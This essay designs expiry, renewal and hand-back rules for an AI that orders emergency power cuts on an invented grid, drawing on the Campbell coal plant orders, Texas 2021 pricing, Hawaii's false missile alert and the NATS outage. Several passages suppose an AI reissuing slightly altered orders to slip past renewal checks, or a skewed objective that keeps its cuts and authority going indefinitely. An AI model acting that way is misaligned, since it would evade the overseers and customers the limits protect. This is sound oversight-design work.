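The AI's speed matters most in the first ten minutes of a shortage. Once 24 cuts are in place, replacing them every four hours takes six decisions an hour, and a controller who needs two minutes for each can make 30. A normal shift could therefore maintain the cuts by hand. But it could not respond to a new shortage the next evening, because issuing another 24 orders in ten minutes would take at least five controllers.

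Suppose the operator needs 48 hours to recall enough people from leave and training to put five controllers on every shift. The authority should then last 72 hours, which includes a day's margin. An operator that could do the same in 12 hours should grant no more than 36 hours.

On this reasoning, the operator has to spend the 72 hours preparing to do without the AI. If the operator has not started recalling staff by the second day, it is using the AI as a permanent replacement for them.

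#### The emergency

The third clock exists so that someone outside the operator must agree that there is still an emergency. Britain's 30-day limit on emergency regulations gives Parliament time to act, but an energy regulator can act faster. Seven days is enough if the regulator's staff need five days to collect readings and hear from customers, and its five board members can meet within the next two.

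### Eighteen orders in a row

The expiry times do not protect any single customer from repeated orders, since 18 four-hour orders would fit within a 72-hour authority. The operator's scope clause already limits each customer to 8 hours under directives in any 24, but that still allows six four-hour orders over the 72 hours. A cap of 8 hours in any 72 would allow two.

| Cap on each customer | Most orders in 72 hours | Most energy an average customer loses | Hours of full 600 MW cuts available |
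|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1,800 MWh | 72 |
| 8 hours in any 24 | 6 | 600 MWh | 60 |
| 8 hours in any 72 | 2 | 200 MWh | 20 |

The tighter cap leaves 20 hours of full cuts, enough for five shortages of four hours each. Three days of evening peaks would use three of these, leaving two in reserve. The cap is too tight for a shortage that continues day and night, but an operator facing one needs more power stations or a wider scheme of cuts that people have had time to design.

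The 72 hours must be a moving window that continues through any renewal of the AI's authority. If the count restarted at each renewal, the AI could cut off a factory for 16 hours in a row, the last eight of one term and the first eight of the next. With a moving window, no customer spends more than 8/72, or about 11 per cent, of a long emergency under directives, even if every rule on renewal fails and the authority is extended repeatedly.

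The authority's 72-hour limit has a similar gap. The trigger's rules end the authority half an hour after supply recovers, and the next shortage would start a new 72 hours. A week of evening shortages could produce seven grants of a few hours each, none of which would reach the limit. A shortage that begins within seven days of the last grant should therefore continue the old count.

### The Campbell power plant

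The J.H. Campbell plant is a 1,420 MW coal-fired power station in Michigan that was due to close on 31 May 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned the closure for years. Michigan's regulators and MISO, the regional grid operator, had approved the plan after finding that the replacement sources would more than make up for the lost power, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

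On 23 May 2025, eight days before the plant was due to close, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to order it to stay available. That section lets the secretary order a power station to run in wartime or when the secretary "determines that an emergency exists" because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or generating facilities, or other causes. The orders in this case could last 90 days, but the secretary could renew them. Plumer (2026) reports in *Court Strikes Down Trump Order to Keep an Aging Coal-Burning Plant Running* that earlier administrations had used the power for a few days at a time in extreme weather.

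| Order | Issued | Ran or runs until |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 May 2025 | 21 August 2025 |
| 2 | 20 August 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| 3 | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| 4 | February 2026 | 18 May 2026 |
| 5 | 19 May 2026 | 16 August 2026 |
| 6 | 14 August 2026 | 14 November 2026 |
| 7 | 13 November 2026 | 12 February 2027 |

If the seventh order runs its full term, orders limited to 90 days each will have kept the plant open for 630 days. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists similar orders that Wright has issued for coal plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado.

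#### The department's case

The Department of Energy's main argument is that a shortage of power stations takes months or years to fix. In its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), the department points out that the word "imminent" does not appear in the statute, and argues that a secretary who had to wait until a blackout was imminent could do little to prevent it. Its regulations, in force since 1981, count long periods of insufficient supply caused by poor planning as emergencies.

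The fifth order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-22*, adds a practical reason for continuous operation. Stopping and restarting an old coal plant can cause a fault that takes 30 to 60 days to repair, and reopening the plant would be harder still once staff had left and dismantling had begun. The department also cites a January 2026 storm during which MISO declared emergency alerts. A coalition of states led by West Virginia supports the department, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*.

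The argument about restarting the plant is serious, because letting an order lapse may be harder to undo than renewing it. But it applied equally in May 2025 and May 2026, so it could justify renewal for as long as the plant exists. The fifth order states that the emergency will probably continue in later years.

Much of the evidence for the fifth order was also old. The department cited the January storm and a reliability assessment from that month that put the region at high risk of shortfalls over five years, but it also relied on a summer assessment from May 2025, congressional testimony from March 2025 and grid reports from 2021 to 2024. A survey it cited had projected a possible surplus for summer 2026, the season the order covered. The latest winter assessment rated the region's risk for 2026 as normal, and the department responded by citing two earlier ones that were more pessimistic.

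The department also treated the plant's steady output as a sign that the region needed it. That is weak evidence, since the plant was open only because of the orders.

#### The ruling of September 2026

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental organizations challenged the first order. At the hearing in May 2026, Michigan's lawyer argued that the department's reading would let the secretary override any state's planning "with no limiting principle", Utility Dive reported.

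On 11 September 2026, the three judges agreed that the department had exceeded its power. They held that section 202(c) applies when inadequate supply risks substantial harm and the department "in particular", rather than the states, needs to act immediately. Two neighbouring provisions give states and utilities ways to prevent or respond to a shortage, so the court read the emergency power as a last resort. The judges were concerned that the department's definition "invites frequent federal interventions" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

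The order the judges struck down had expired on 21 August 2025, more than a year before their ruling. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*, written shortly after the hearing, explains that both sides had asked for a decision anyway. US courts normally dismiss a case about an order that no longer applies, but they can make an exception for a dispute that is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a court to hear it. The government had also asked the judges to leave the expired order in place while it gathered more evidence, if they ruled against it.

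The court ruled 476 days after the first order was issued, more than five times as long as the order lasted. Challengers first had to ask the department to reconsider, and it published its full answer on the second order in January 2026, two months after that order had ended.

#### What happened to the later orders

The plant kept running. Consumers Energy told Plumer that the case concerned only the first order, and by then the sixth was in force. The company also promised to follow the law.

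Two months later Wright issued the seventh order. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) maintains that the original emergency conditions persist and that keeping plants like Campbell available has prevented blackouts. Daly's *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026) reports that environmental groups reply that there is no evidence the plant was ever needed to prevent blackouts. Daly describes the new order as defying the court, though the judges had ruled only on the first order.

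The full appeals court refused the Department of Energy's (DOE) request to rehear the case, the Michigan Department of Attorney General announced on 7 December in *Federal Court Denies DOE Rehearing on Campbell Coal Plant Order* (2026). DOE could still go to the Supreme Court. The ruling's reasoning will make the later orders hard to defend, but the challengers have had to contest each one separately. By August 2026, Michigan had filed five requests for rehearing and four petitions for review, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel to Challenge 6th Unlawful DOE Order Forcing Operation* (2026).

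Estimates of the cost vary widely. Plumer cites a company filing that puts it at $259 million by the end of June 2026, while Michigan's attorney general gives $295 million for the same period. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that the company had spent more than $300 million by November. Yet in May the company's lawyer told the court that the net cost so far was $43 million, Inside Climate News reported. That figure may subtract what the plant earned by selling electricity.

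Michigan is contesting the federal energy regulator's decision to let the company spread the cost over customers in 11 states and one Canadian province. Environmental groups estimate the cost at more than $600,000 a day. At that rate, each 90-day renewal adds about $54 million.

The 90-day limit made the secretary sign a new order every three months, but no one else had to agree. The secretary declared the emergency, used the power and decided whether to renew it. An operator that let its responsible officer renew the AI's authority alone would have the same weakness. With a 72-hour term, the authority would expire and be renewed many times before any court could rule.

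### Who has to act to end an emergency

#### The National Emergencies Act

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US national emergency ends after a year unless the president gives notice that it will continue. The notice can be a page long and requires nobody's consent. Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority vote in both houses, without the president's signature.

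Congress lost that check in 1983, when the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress amended the act in 1985, so ending an emergency now takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell short of two thirds, so the emergency continued. Congress did end the Covid emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution.

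More than 40 US national emergencies are still in force. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, after Iranian students took US diplomats hostage in Tehran. It has continued even though the hostages came home in January 1981.

#### The 150-day limit on tariffs

Unlike a national emergency, which continues if Congress does nothing, tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 end after 150 days unless Congress passes an act to extend them. The section lets a president impose tariffs of up to 15 per cent to deal with a serious balance-of-payments problem, meaning that far more money is leaving the country than entering it.

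President Trump used Section 122 in February 2026, after the Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs. The new tariffs took effect on 24 February, so their 150-day limit ended in late July. Section 122 does not expressly forbid a president to let such tariffs lapse and then proclaim new ones on similar grounds. Other trade laws allow tariffs with no 150-day limit, but require an investigation first. A firm expiry date can therefore end one measure while the policy behind it continues.

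#### State reforms since the pandemic

Several US states rewrote their emergency laws after governors renewed Covid orders for months. In 2021 Kentucky's legislature limited many of a governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless it extends them. That year, Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution to end disaster declarations after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Lawmakers there can also end a declaration early by a simple majority, without the governor's signature.

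In both states, once a declaration has expired, the governor also cannot issue a new one based on "the same or substantially similar facts" without the legislature's approval. The Campbell orders show why this matters, since the secretary relied on largely the same facts each time. It is too early to say how well the reforms work, because no state has since faced an emergency as long as the pandemic.

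A gate that checks an AI's orders cannot reliably decide whether two sets of facts are similar, because that takes judgement. The rule that any shortage within seven days continues the old count is cruder, but a program can apply it.

### Rising majorities and their critics

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) a "supermajoritarian escalator", in which each renewal needs more votes than the last. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, each two-month extension would need 60 per cent, then 70, then 80.

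The reasoning is that fear and loyalty produce large majorities just after an attack, when the need is also clearest, so later extensions should require more votes. In a legislature of 100 members, it would take 50 opponents to block the first extension but only 21 to block the fourth. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60 per cent.

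Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that such rules work in an emergency. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that during a crisis legislators and judges know less than the executive, act more slowly, and usually defer to it, often sensibly. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that laws such as the National Emergencies Act have done little to restrain presidents, who answer mainly to public opinion and the next election.

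Campbell gives each side some support. The plant stayed open even though a court ruled against the government, much as Posner and Vermeule would expect. But the department issued a new order each time one ran out, which suggests that it took the 90-day limit seriously. It didn't need to break the limit because it could renew at will. The result might have been different if each renewal had required another body's vote. The emergencies since 1979 also show what happens when one person can renew alone, so they don't test Ackerman's proposal.

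An expiry date is easier to enforce on an AI than on a president. A president who ignores one keeps the staff and the police, whereas an AI needs a working connection to its customers. If the gate stops forwarding directives at hour 72, and only the regulator can extend that deadline, the authority ends whether or not anybody in the control room agrees. Posner and Vermeule's doubt then applies to the regulator, which may approve anything during a blackout scare. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would help a little, since one or two calm members of a small board could then block an extension.

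A drafter can also shorten the term at each renewal. If every term is half as long as the one before, the total is

72 + 36 + 18 + 9 + … < 144 hours

so the authority can never last more than six days, however willing the regulator is. This would be a poor rule for a government in a long war. It suits an AI that is filling in until people can take over, because their need for it should shrink each day.

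### Why renewal by an AI needs stricter rules

#### Reissuing orders costs it nothing

Renewing an order takes a human official some effort. The fifth Campbell order was 12 pages long, and the secretary had to sign it. To keep 24 cuts in place for 72 hours, the AI would issue 432 directives, 18 for each cut. It could attach 12 pages of reasons to every directive, so a long justification would not show that anyone had thought about it.

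An AI can also change an order slightly and present it as a new one. If a 25 MW cut expires and the AI orders the same factory to cut 24.9 MW, a program that compares only the wording may not recognize the second order as a renewal. The gate should therefore count the hours each customer has spent under orders of any kind.

#### Its objective may favour continuing

Suppose ending the cuts now carries a probability p that the shortage returns, which would cause harm H. Keeping the cuts for another four hours costs customers c in lost production. Continuing is worthwhile if

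p × H > c

If H is $20 million and c is $1 million, the cuts should continue only while p is above 5 per cent. But if engineers gave the AI an objective that counted only a tenth of the customers' losses, the AI would continue them until p fell to 0.5 per cent. If the objective counted only blackouts, the AI would continue the cuts indefinitely, because the risk on a real grid is never zero.

This could happen even if the AI had no wish to keep its power. A cautious official whom the public blames for blackouts but not for lost production has a similar bias. The operator can inspect a mathematical objective for this bias in advance, but has to test a language model and repeat the tests whenever its instructions change.

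#### The cuts hide the evidence

While 600 MW of cuts are in force, the grid may look healthy, and an AI could treat that as proof that the cuts are working and must continue. It could also treat a worsening shortage as proof that they must continue. The department's claim that the Campbell plant prevented blackouts is hard to test for the same reason.

The operator should instead estimate what would happen without the cuts:

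cuts still needed = cuts in force − spare supply

Spare supply is the power available beyond current demand and the required reserve. If the grid has 350 MW to spare while 600 MW of cuts are in force, it still needs 600 − 350 = 250 MW of cuts. The AI should lift the other 350 MW, and a renewal should cover only the 250 MW. The trigger's test for ending the authority has to use the same calculation, or the authority would end as soon as the cuts took effect.

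The operator can also test the estimate by releasing two 25 MW cuts and checking whether spare supply falls by about 50 MW. It can repeat this every half hour at little risk, since the AI could restore the cuts within a minute.

### Who may renew, on what evidence and how often

The AI should have no part in renewal decisions, and the operator should not make them alone, because cuts may cost it less than buying power. The regulator's five-member board can meet within two days, so it can vote on a renewal before the first 72 hours end.

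| Term | Who decides | Longest term | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | The trigger, with the responsible officer's confirmation | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First renewal | Three of the five board members | 36 hours | 108 hours |
| Second renewal | Four of the five | 18 hours | 126 hours |
| Afterwards | Nobody may renew | None | 126 hours |

The total of 126 hours fits within the seven-day emergency. If the emergency continues after that, the board can extend it so that people can keep ordering cuts, but the extension does not restore the AI's authority.

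The officer should write the request for renewal personally. The AI may supply readings but not arguments, because experts tend to adopt an AI agent's reasoning without noticing, as the specialists in Anthropic's trial did. The request should explain why the danger calls for immediate action by the AI in particular, when controllers have had three days to prepare. This is the question the court asked about section 202(c), adapted to the grid. An officer who cannot answer it has no case for keeping the AI in charge, even if there is still a shortage.

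The evidence should also be newer than the last grant, because a renewal that uses the same readings as the first grant only repeats the first decision. For the same reason, the board should vote on a renewal only in the last 12 hours of a term. Otherwise, it could approve all the renewals on the first day.

These rules could end the AI's authority during a real shortage. If the operator has not recalled enough controllers by then, the automatic relays may disconnect customers indiscriminately. A drafter who finds that risk too high should run an exercise to measure how long people need to take over, then openly lengthen the first term rather than make renewal easier.

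The following clause sets out the rules for the invented grid operator.

1. **Expiry.** A directive ends after 4 hours at most, and earlier if the AI's authority or the declared emergency ends. The authority ends after 72 hours and the emergency after 7 days, unless the regulator's board renews them. If the board does not vote, they end.
2. **Counting.** If a new shortage begins within 7 days of the end of the last authority, the 72 hours run from the start of that authority.
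3. **Cumulative burden.** No customer may be under directives for more than 8 hours in any 72, including time under an earlier authority. This replaces the limit of 8 hours in any 24.
4. **Renewal.** The board may renew the authority once for up to 36 hours, by three votes of five, and once more for up to 18 hours, by four votes of five. It shall vote in the last 12 hours of the current term.
5. **Evidence.** The responsible officer shall write and sign the request. It shall state the cuts still needed, from readings less than one hour old, and explain why people cannot yet issue the orders themselves. Neither the AI's past directives nor their number is evidence of need.
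6. **Amount.** A renewed authority covers only the cuts still needed, up to 600 MW.
7. **Effect of a ruling.** If a court or the regulator finds that the grounds for an authority were insufficient, every later authority that rests on the same grounds ends at once.
8. **Control of the clock.** Only the regulator may extend the time after which the gate stops forwarding directives.

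## Returning to ordinary rules and human control

After the AI's authority to issue orders expires, customers still have to start drawing power again, people have to take over the decisions, and the operator has to settle the cost of the cuts. The operator needs to write a plan for this return, or reversion, before any emergency starts.

| Question | Answer for the invented grid |
|---|---|
| What should the grid return to? | The ordinary rules, with each customer free to choose how much power it draws |
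| Who or what starts the return? | The gate, the separate program that checks the AI's orders, when supply recovers or time runs out |
| What happens to acts already done? | Orders that were valid stay valid, and the operator pays for cuts that lasted too long |
| Can people do the work? | Two officers can make 40 decisions an hour, and reserves have to cover the rest |

The operator should restore the ordinary rules, not the exact conditions before the emergency. A factory that drew 50 MW at noon may have sent its workers home and need only 10 MW at six o'clock.

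Temporary settings are easier to forget than orders. During the emergency, staff may have given the AI access to extra meters, redirected customers' calls or tightened a limit in the gate. They should list each change with an end time and the name of the person who will undo it. In Texas, a figure that staff typed into a formula stayed there for 32 hours after the last power cuts ended.

### The Texas price order

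In February 2021, a winter storm froze almost half of the power-generating equipment in Texas. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency spent just over four minutes at or below 59.4 Hz, a level at which the whole grid fails after nine minutes. ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered widespread power cuts to prevent a grid-wide failure. The account of the price orders below comes from the Supreme Court of Texas's decision in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024).

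Texas pays power companies only for the energy they produce, so it relies on high prices to bring in more supply during a shortage. A formula raises the price as reserves fall. In 2021 the maximum was $9,000 per MWh, and the price was supposed to approach it whenever ERCOT was cutting power to customers. But on 15 February the price dropped at times to about $1,200. ERCOT was holding some power back to keep the grid stable, and believed this reserve had lowered the price in the formula as if the cuts had ended.

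That evening the state regulator, the Public Utility Commission, ordered ERCOT to make its prices account for customer demand "that is being shed", meaning cut off. ERCOT's staff raised the price to $9,000 by typing a value into the formula. They lifted the last of the cuts at 11:55 p.m. on 17 February but left the value in place until the morning of 19 February.

#### Whether the price should have ended with the cuts

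The independent market monitor, a firm that checks the Texas market for the regulator, concluded that ERCOT had exceeded the order. Mondaq's *More Polar Vortex 2021 Fallout and Texas Two Step* reprints much of its letter. The monitor accepted that a very high price makes sense during power cuts, but thought it equally important that the price fall once customers have power again. It estimated that the extra 32 hours cost $16 billion. About $1.5 billion of that went to generators for energy that nobody needed or produced.

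ERCOT's chief executive told legislators that the decision "was not an error" and defended it with six reasons (Magness, 2021, *Texas House State Affairs Committee*). Some Texans had been without heat for days and needed power that stayed on. Power stations that had returned to service kept failing. Forecast demand for the next two mornings exceeded the available supply. Crews still had to reconnect some customers by hand, so nobody could predict how fast demand would rise. Large industrial customers that had shut down because of the price might all return at once. ERCOT also wanted more generation to serve customers reliably over the longer term.

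These were real risks, and Magness's timeline shows that ERCOT discussed them with the regulator's chair that night. But ERCOT did not publish its notice to the market until 7:46 a.m. on 18 February, nearly eight hours after the cuts had ended. The order also did not say when it would end, though one sentence doing so could have prevented a later dispute. The monitor read the order as ending with the cuts, while the regulator later argued in court that it had ended when the market returned to normal on 19 February.

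Watson (2021) reported for S&P Global that when the emergency ended, the price fell from almost $9,000 at 9 a.m. to less than $5 by 2 p.m. Supply was therefore plentiful by that afternoon, but this does not show that it was secure a day earlier.

#### The refusal to change the prices afterwards

The monitor asked the regulator to correct the prices for the disputed period, but it declined on 5 March 2021. Its new chair, Arthur D'Andrea, argued that companies had made decisions based on the published prices and that it was "nearly impossible to unscramble this sort of egg", according to a second S&P Global report by Watson (2021). Many companies had also protected themselves against price changes with contracts on other markets, some due to settle that afternoon. A correction meant to protect consumers might therefore bankrupt a city or a cooperative.

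Two days earlier, the commission had ordered ERCOT to take back payments for reserve services that companies had failed to provide during the storm. That was an easier case, because a company can hardly claim that it relied on being paid for something it did not deliver. Buyers and sellers of energy had a better argument that they had relied on the price. People come to rely more on a mistaken measure the longer it lasts.

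#### What the Supreme Court decided

Luminant, a power company that says it lost a billion dollars buying electricity during the storm, challenged the regulator's orders. It won in the court of appeals, but on 14 June 2024 the Supreme Court of Texas reversed that judgment. The court decided that:

- Luminant could sue even though the orders had expired, since otherwise nobody could ever challenge a short-lived rule.
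- The regulator had the statutory power to issue the orders, because the aim of letting competition set prices sometimes has to yield to keeping the grid reliable.
- The regulator had substantially followed the procedure for emergency rules. It never filed the orders for official publication, but it posted them online at once, which informed companies sooner.

The court did not decide whether the high price was necessary, or whether the price or the power cuts saved the grid. It reviewed the regulator's orders, not ERCOT's decision to hold the price for another 32 hours. Luminant challenged its bills in a separate proceeding, which had been on hold until the court ruled.

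The judges disagreed with D'Andrea about undoing the trades. ERCOT's rules allow it to recalculate payments across the whole market, and it had done so shortly before the storm. The law firm Reed Smith concludes that the authorities could have changed the prices but did not have to.

#### How Texas changed its rules

Texas has since tied the end of the maximum price to a fact anyone can check: whether ERCOT is still ordering power cuts. ERCOT's *Revisions to Real-Time Reliability Deployment Price Adder to Consider Firm Load Shed* (2021) sets out the rule, which ERCOT and the monitor proposed together and which took effect on 1 July 2021. It raises the price to the maximum while ERCOT is ordering cuts at the highest alert level. A comment in ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2021) clarifies that the adjustment ends once ERCOT stops ordering cuts.

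A later programme adds a time limit. If prices are at the maximum, now $5,000, for 12 hours within any 24, the cap on offers falls to $2,000, according to Freestone County Times' *Emergency Pricing Program (EPP) to Set New Limit on Wholesale Electricity Prices*. The lower cap lasts 24 hours. If ERCOT is in emergency operations at the time, the cap lasts until 24 hours after ERCOT leaves them.

The hypothetical grid operator needs both protections. The gate should start the return to ordinary rules when measured supply has recovered, and a time limit should start it if the measurement fails. Anyone who wants the cuts to continue would then have to obtain a new decision, whereas in Texas the price stayed in place because nobody removed it.

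The operator should also decide in advance how it will compensate customers for a late return to ordinary rules. It cannot restore lost production, but it can use the log to work out how long each cut continued after the grid no longer needed it. If 600 MW of cuts ended two hours late, customers would have gone without 1,200 MWh, and the operator could pay for it at a rate published beforehand. If a court later finds an order invalid, that finding should not expose customers who obeyed it to claims from their own buyers.

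### Restoring power in steps

ERCOT's concern about industrial customers returning at the same time applies to any grid after large cuts. ERCOT could not control when those customers came back, so it used the price to slow them down. The invented operator can stagger their return more cheaply, because each of its orders has an end time and it can set different end times for different customers.

The operator restores the 600 MW in four steps of 150 MW, ten minutes apart. Each step releases six average customers.

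| Minutes after the first step | Total restored | Cuts still in force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 MW | 450 MW |
| 10 | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| 20 | 450 MW | 150 MW |
| 30 | 600 MW | 0 MW |

Demand is allowed to change by at most 100 MW a minute, so each step takes at least a minute and a half. Staff then have about eight minutes to see how the grid responds. If they released everyone as fast as the limit allows, all 600 MW would be back in six minutes, perhaps before anyone noticed that a power station had failed again.

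With a gradual release, customers lose 150 MWh more than with an immediate one (450 + 300 + 150 MW, for 10 minutes each). This is small compared with the 2,400 MWh they lose during four hours of full cuts.

Before each step, the gate should check that the grid has enough spare supply. Suppose 350 MW is spare while all the cuts are in force. The first step reduces that to 200 MW and the second to 50 MW. The third step then has to wait, so 300 MW of cuts stay in place until supply improves or the orders expire.

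Returning customers may also draw more power than they did before. For example, a cold store that has warmed up must run its compressors harder for a while. If demand returned 20 per cent higher than expected, each step would add 180 MW, so the gate should require at least that much spare supply.

These steps require an exception to the operator's earlier expiry rule, under which every order ends when the authority does. If supply recovered on the second day, ending the authority under that rule would release all 24 customers at once. Instead, the AI should immediately lose the power to issue new orders, while existing orders end over the next 30 minutes. If the authority lasts the full 72 hours, the steps should begin at 71 hours and 30 minutes so that the last one falls on the limit.

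### The false missile alert in Hawaii

Sometimes the operator has to withdraw a single mistaken order quickly, without waiting for the shortage to end. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency falsely warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to correct the warning on people's phones, televisions and radios.

Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, described the events for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor began an unannounced drill by playing a recording that included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". One officer apparently heard only the second phrase and sent a real alert two minutes later.

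| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel further transmission |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the post, having earlier been unable to because he did not know his password |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss how to send a correction through the alert system |
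| 8:30 | They call the federal emergency agency, FEMA, which agrees on the type of message |
| 8:31 | A manager starts writing the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out |

The agency knew almost immediately that the alert was false. The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from sending the alert again, but it didn't remove the message from people's phones or include a notice that they were safe.

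Staff had prepared thoroughly to send an alert and hardly at all to correct one:

| | Sending the alert | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A template in a menu | Staff wrote a new message |
| Type of message | Already set | Staff had to choose one and ask FEMA |
| Procedure | A checklist that staff had refined over months | None |
| Final step | One click to confirm | Another 14 minutes after staff began writing |

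Hawaii's own review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), also names the lack of any system for responding to a false alert as the main cause of the delay. The Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, a summary of the FCC's final report, adds that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay.

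The agency has since written a correction template. It has also added a cancellation command that staff can use within seconds, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). In his Senate testimony, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) recommended that agencies send corrections through the same systems as the original alert.

The grid operator should have separate commands for stopping the AI and for releasing customers from its orders. If an officer only stops the AI, 24 factories may keep obeying orders that nobody backs, just as people in Hawaii stayed in shelter after the cancellation. Whenever the software issues an order, it should also prepare a withdrawal message that an officer can send through the same channel with one action.

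Withdrawing an order should also require fewer people than issuing one. Hawaii now requires two people to approve an alert, which is sensible because an alert can cause panic. But if the grid operator's officer releases one 25 MW customer by mistake, the AI can replace that cut in under a minute. Releasing all 24 customers at once is dangerous, so in that case the gate should apply the ten-minute steps unless the cuts themselves are endangering people.

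### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

Returning control to people works only if they can handle the number of decisions. On the public holiday of 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans failed at NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the UK. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) examined what happened.

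The fault began with a correctly written plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software searched for the place where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and found the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Devil's Lake was on the flight's route, and the software matched the code to it instead of Deauville, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The main system shut itself down to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers.

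The backup system then took over, ran the same software on the same plan and also shut down. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies and were in separate rooms, which protects against broken hardware but not against a shared software error.

Staff began entering plans by hand at seven terminals. They could handle about 60 an hour, while the automatic system handles up to 800 in a typical busy hour. A second control centre also had terminals, but its staff had no training in entering complete plans.

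| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop and manual entry begins |
| 08:59 | The engineer on site tries to restart the software |
| 09:06 | The engineer on site contacts a specialist on call at home |
| 10:12 | They agree that the specialist should come in |
| 11:00 | The first restrictions take effect, at 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts a design expert |
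| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:32 | The stored flight plans run out |
| 12:39 | NATS speaks to the software's manufacturer |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to lift the restrictions |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Controllers started with four hours of stored plans, but these became less accurate as flights changed speed or route. NATS estimates that staff can keep up with such changes by hand for only about two hours. No safety incidents resulted, because NATS cut traffic to what its staff could manage. The failure still affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

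#### Why the repair took six hours

Restarting the system did not help because a separate messaging system kept the faulty plan at the front of its queue and resent it each time the two systems reconnected, causing another shutdown. The manufacturer's engineers, who knew how the two systems worked together, estimate that they found the solution within half an hour of NATS contacting them.

The panel listed several causes of delay, and the grid operator can prepare for each of them.

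| What delayed NATS | What the grid operator can do |
|---|---|
| The specialist who could restart the hardware took an hour and a half to reach the site | Keep someone on site who can withdraw the AI and work without it |
| Engineers worked through the levels of support in order, reaching the design expert after more than three hours | Contact every level at once when the AI fails during an emergency |
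| Nobody called the manufacturer for more than four hours | Call the AI's supplier within the first few minutes |
| Managers made decisions jointly, and no one person ran the incident | Put the responsible officer in charge of the return |
| Staff did not clearly understand what data was waiting in the queue | Show all pending and active orders on a screen that does not depend on the AI |
| Nobody could readily verify the specialist's password | Use a log-in that works when the main system is down |

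The grid operator should also avoid restarting the AI on the same data or relying on a second copy of the same model as a backup. A misleading meter report that causes an error in one copy will probably cause an error in the other. A fixed ranked list of customers is a better backup because it works differently.

According to an addendum to the review, tests in June 2024 showed that the software's 2018 version would have sent the faulty plan to staff and carried on processing the others. The manufacturer rewrote the software in 2021 and left out the check that made this possible, which NATS had never known existed. An operator that updates its AI can therefore unknowingly lose a safe way of failing, even if the new version works better in daily use.

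#### What more staff would have cost

NATS estimates that matching 80 per cent of the automatic system's capacity by hand would require about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year. The 2023 failure cost as much as seven to nine years of this extra staffing. NATS also expects that so much manual entry would introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted that a full manual replacement was not worth it, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements that would delay or reduce restrictions.

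NATS could reduce the number of flights until its staff could cope. The grid operator cannot reduce a shortage that way, so it needs to know precisely how far its staff would fall behind.

### How much work people can take over

To work out its fallback capacity, the operator needs to know how long people take to make each decision without the AI. Suppose an officer needs three minutes per decision to check which cuts are already in force and choose the next one. Two officers can then make 2 × 60 / 3 = 40 decisions an hour, compared with the AI's 144.

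Two officers are enough if the AI fails just after issuing its 24 orders. They can review all of the orders in 36 minutes, and any order an officer adopts can remain in force for up to four hours. A failure at the start of a shortage is dangerous because the grid then needs 24 new orders within ten minutes.

| Minutes since the shortage began | Cuts the two officers have ordered | Cuts still missing |
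|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 MW | 450 MW |
| 18 | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| 27 | 450 MW | 150 MW |
| 36 | 600 MW | 0 MW |

To cover the shortfall, the operator needs reserves that can supply 450 MW at minute ten and about 105 MWh in total by minute 36. Large batteries could do this. At 450 MW, 105 MWh would last only 14 minutes, but the batteries have to supply less power each time the officers issue an order.

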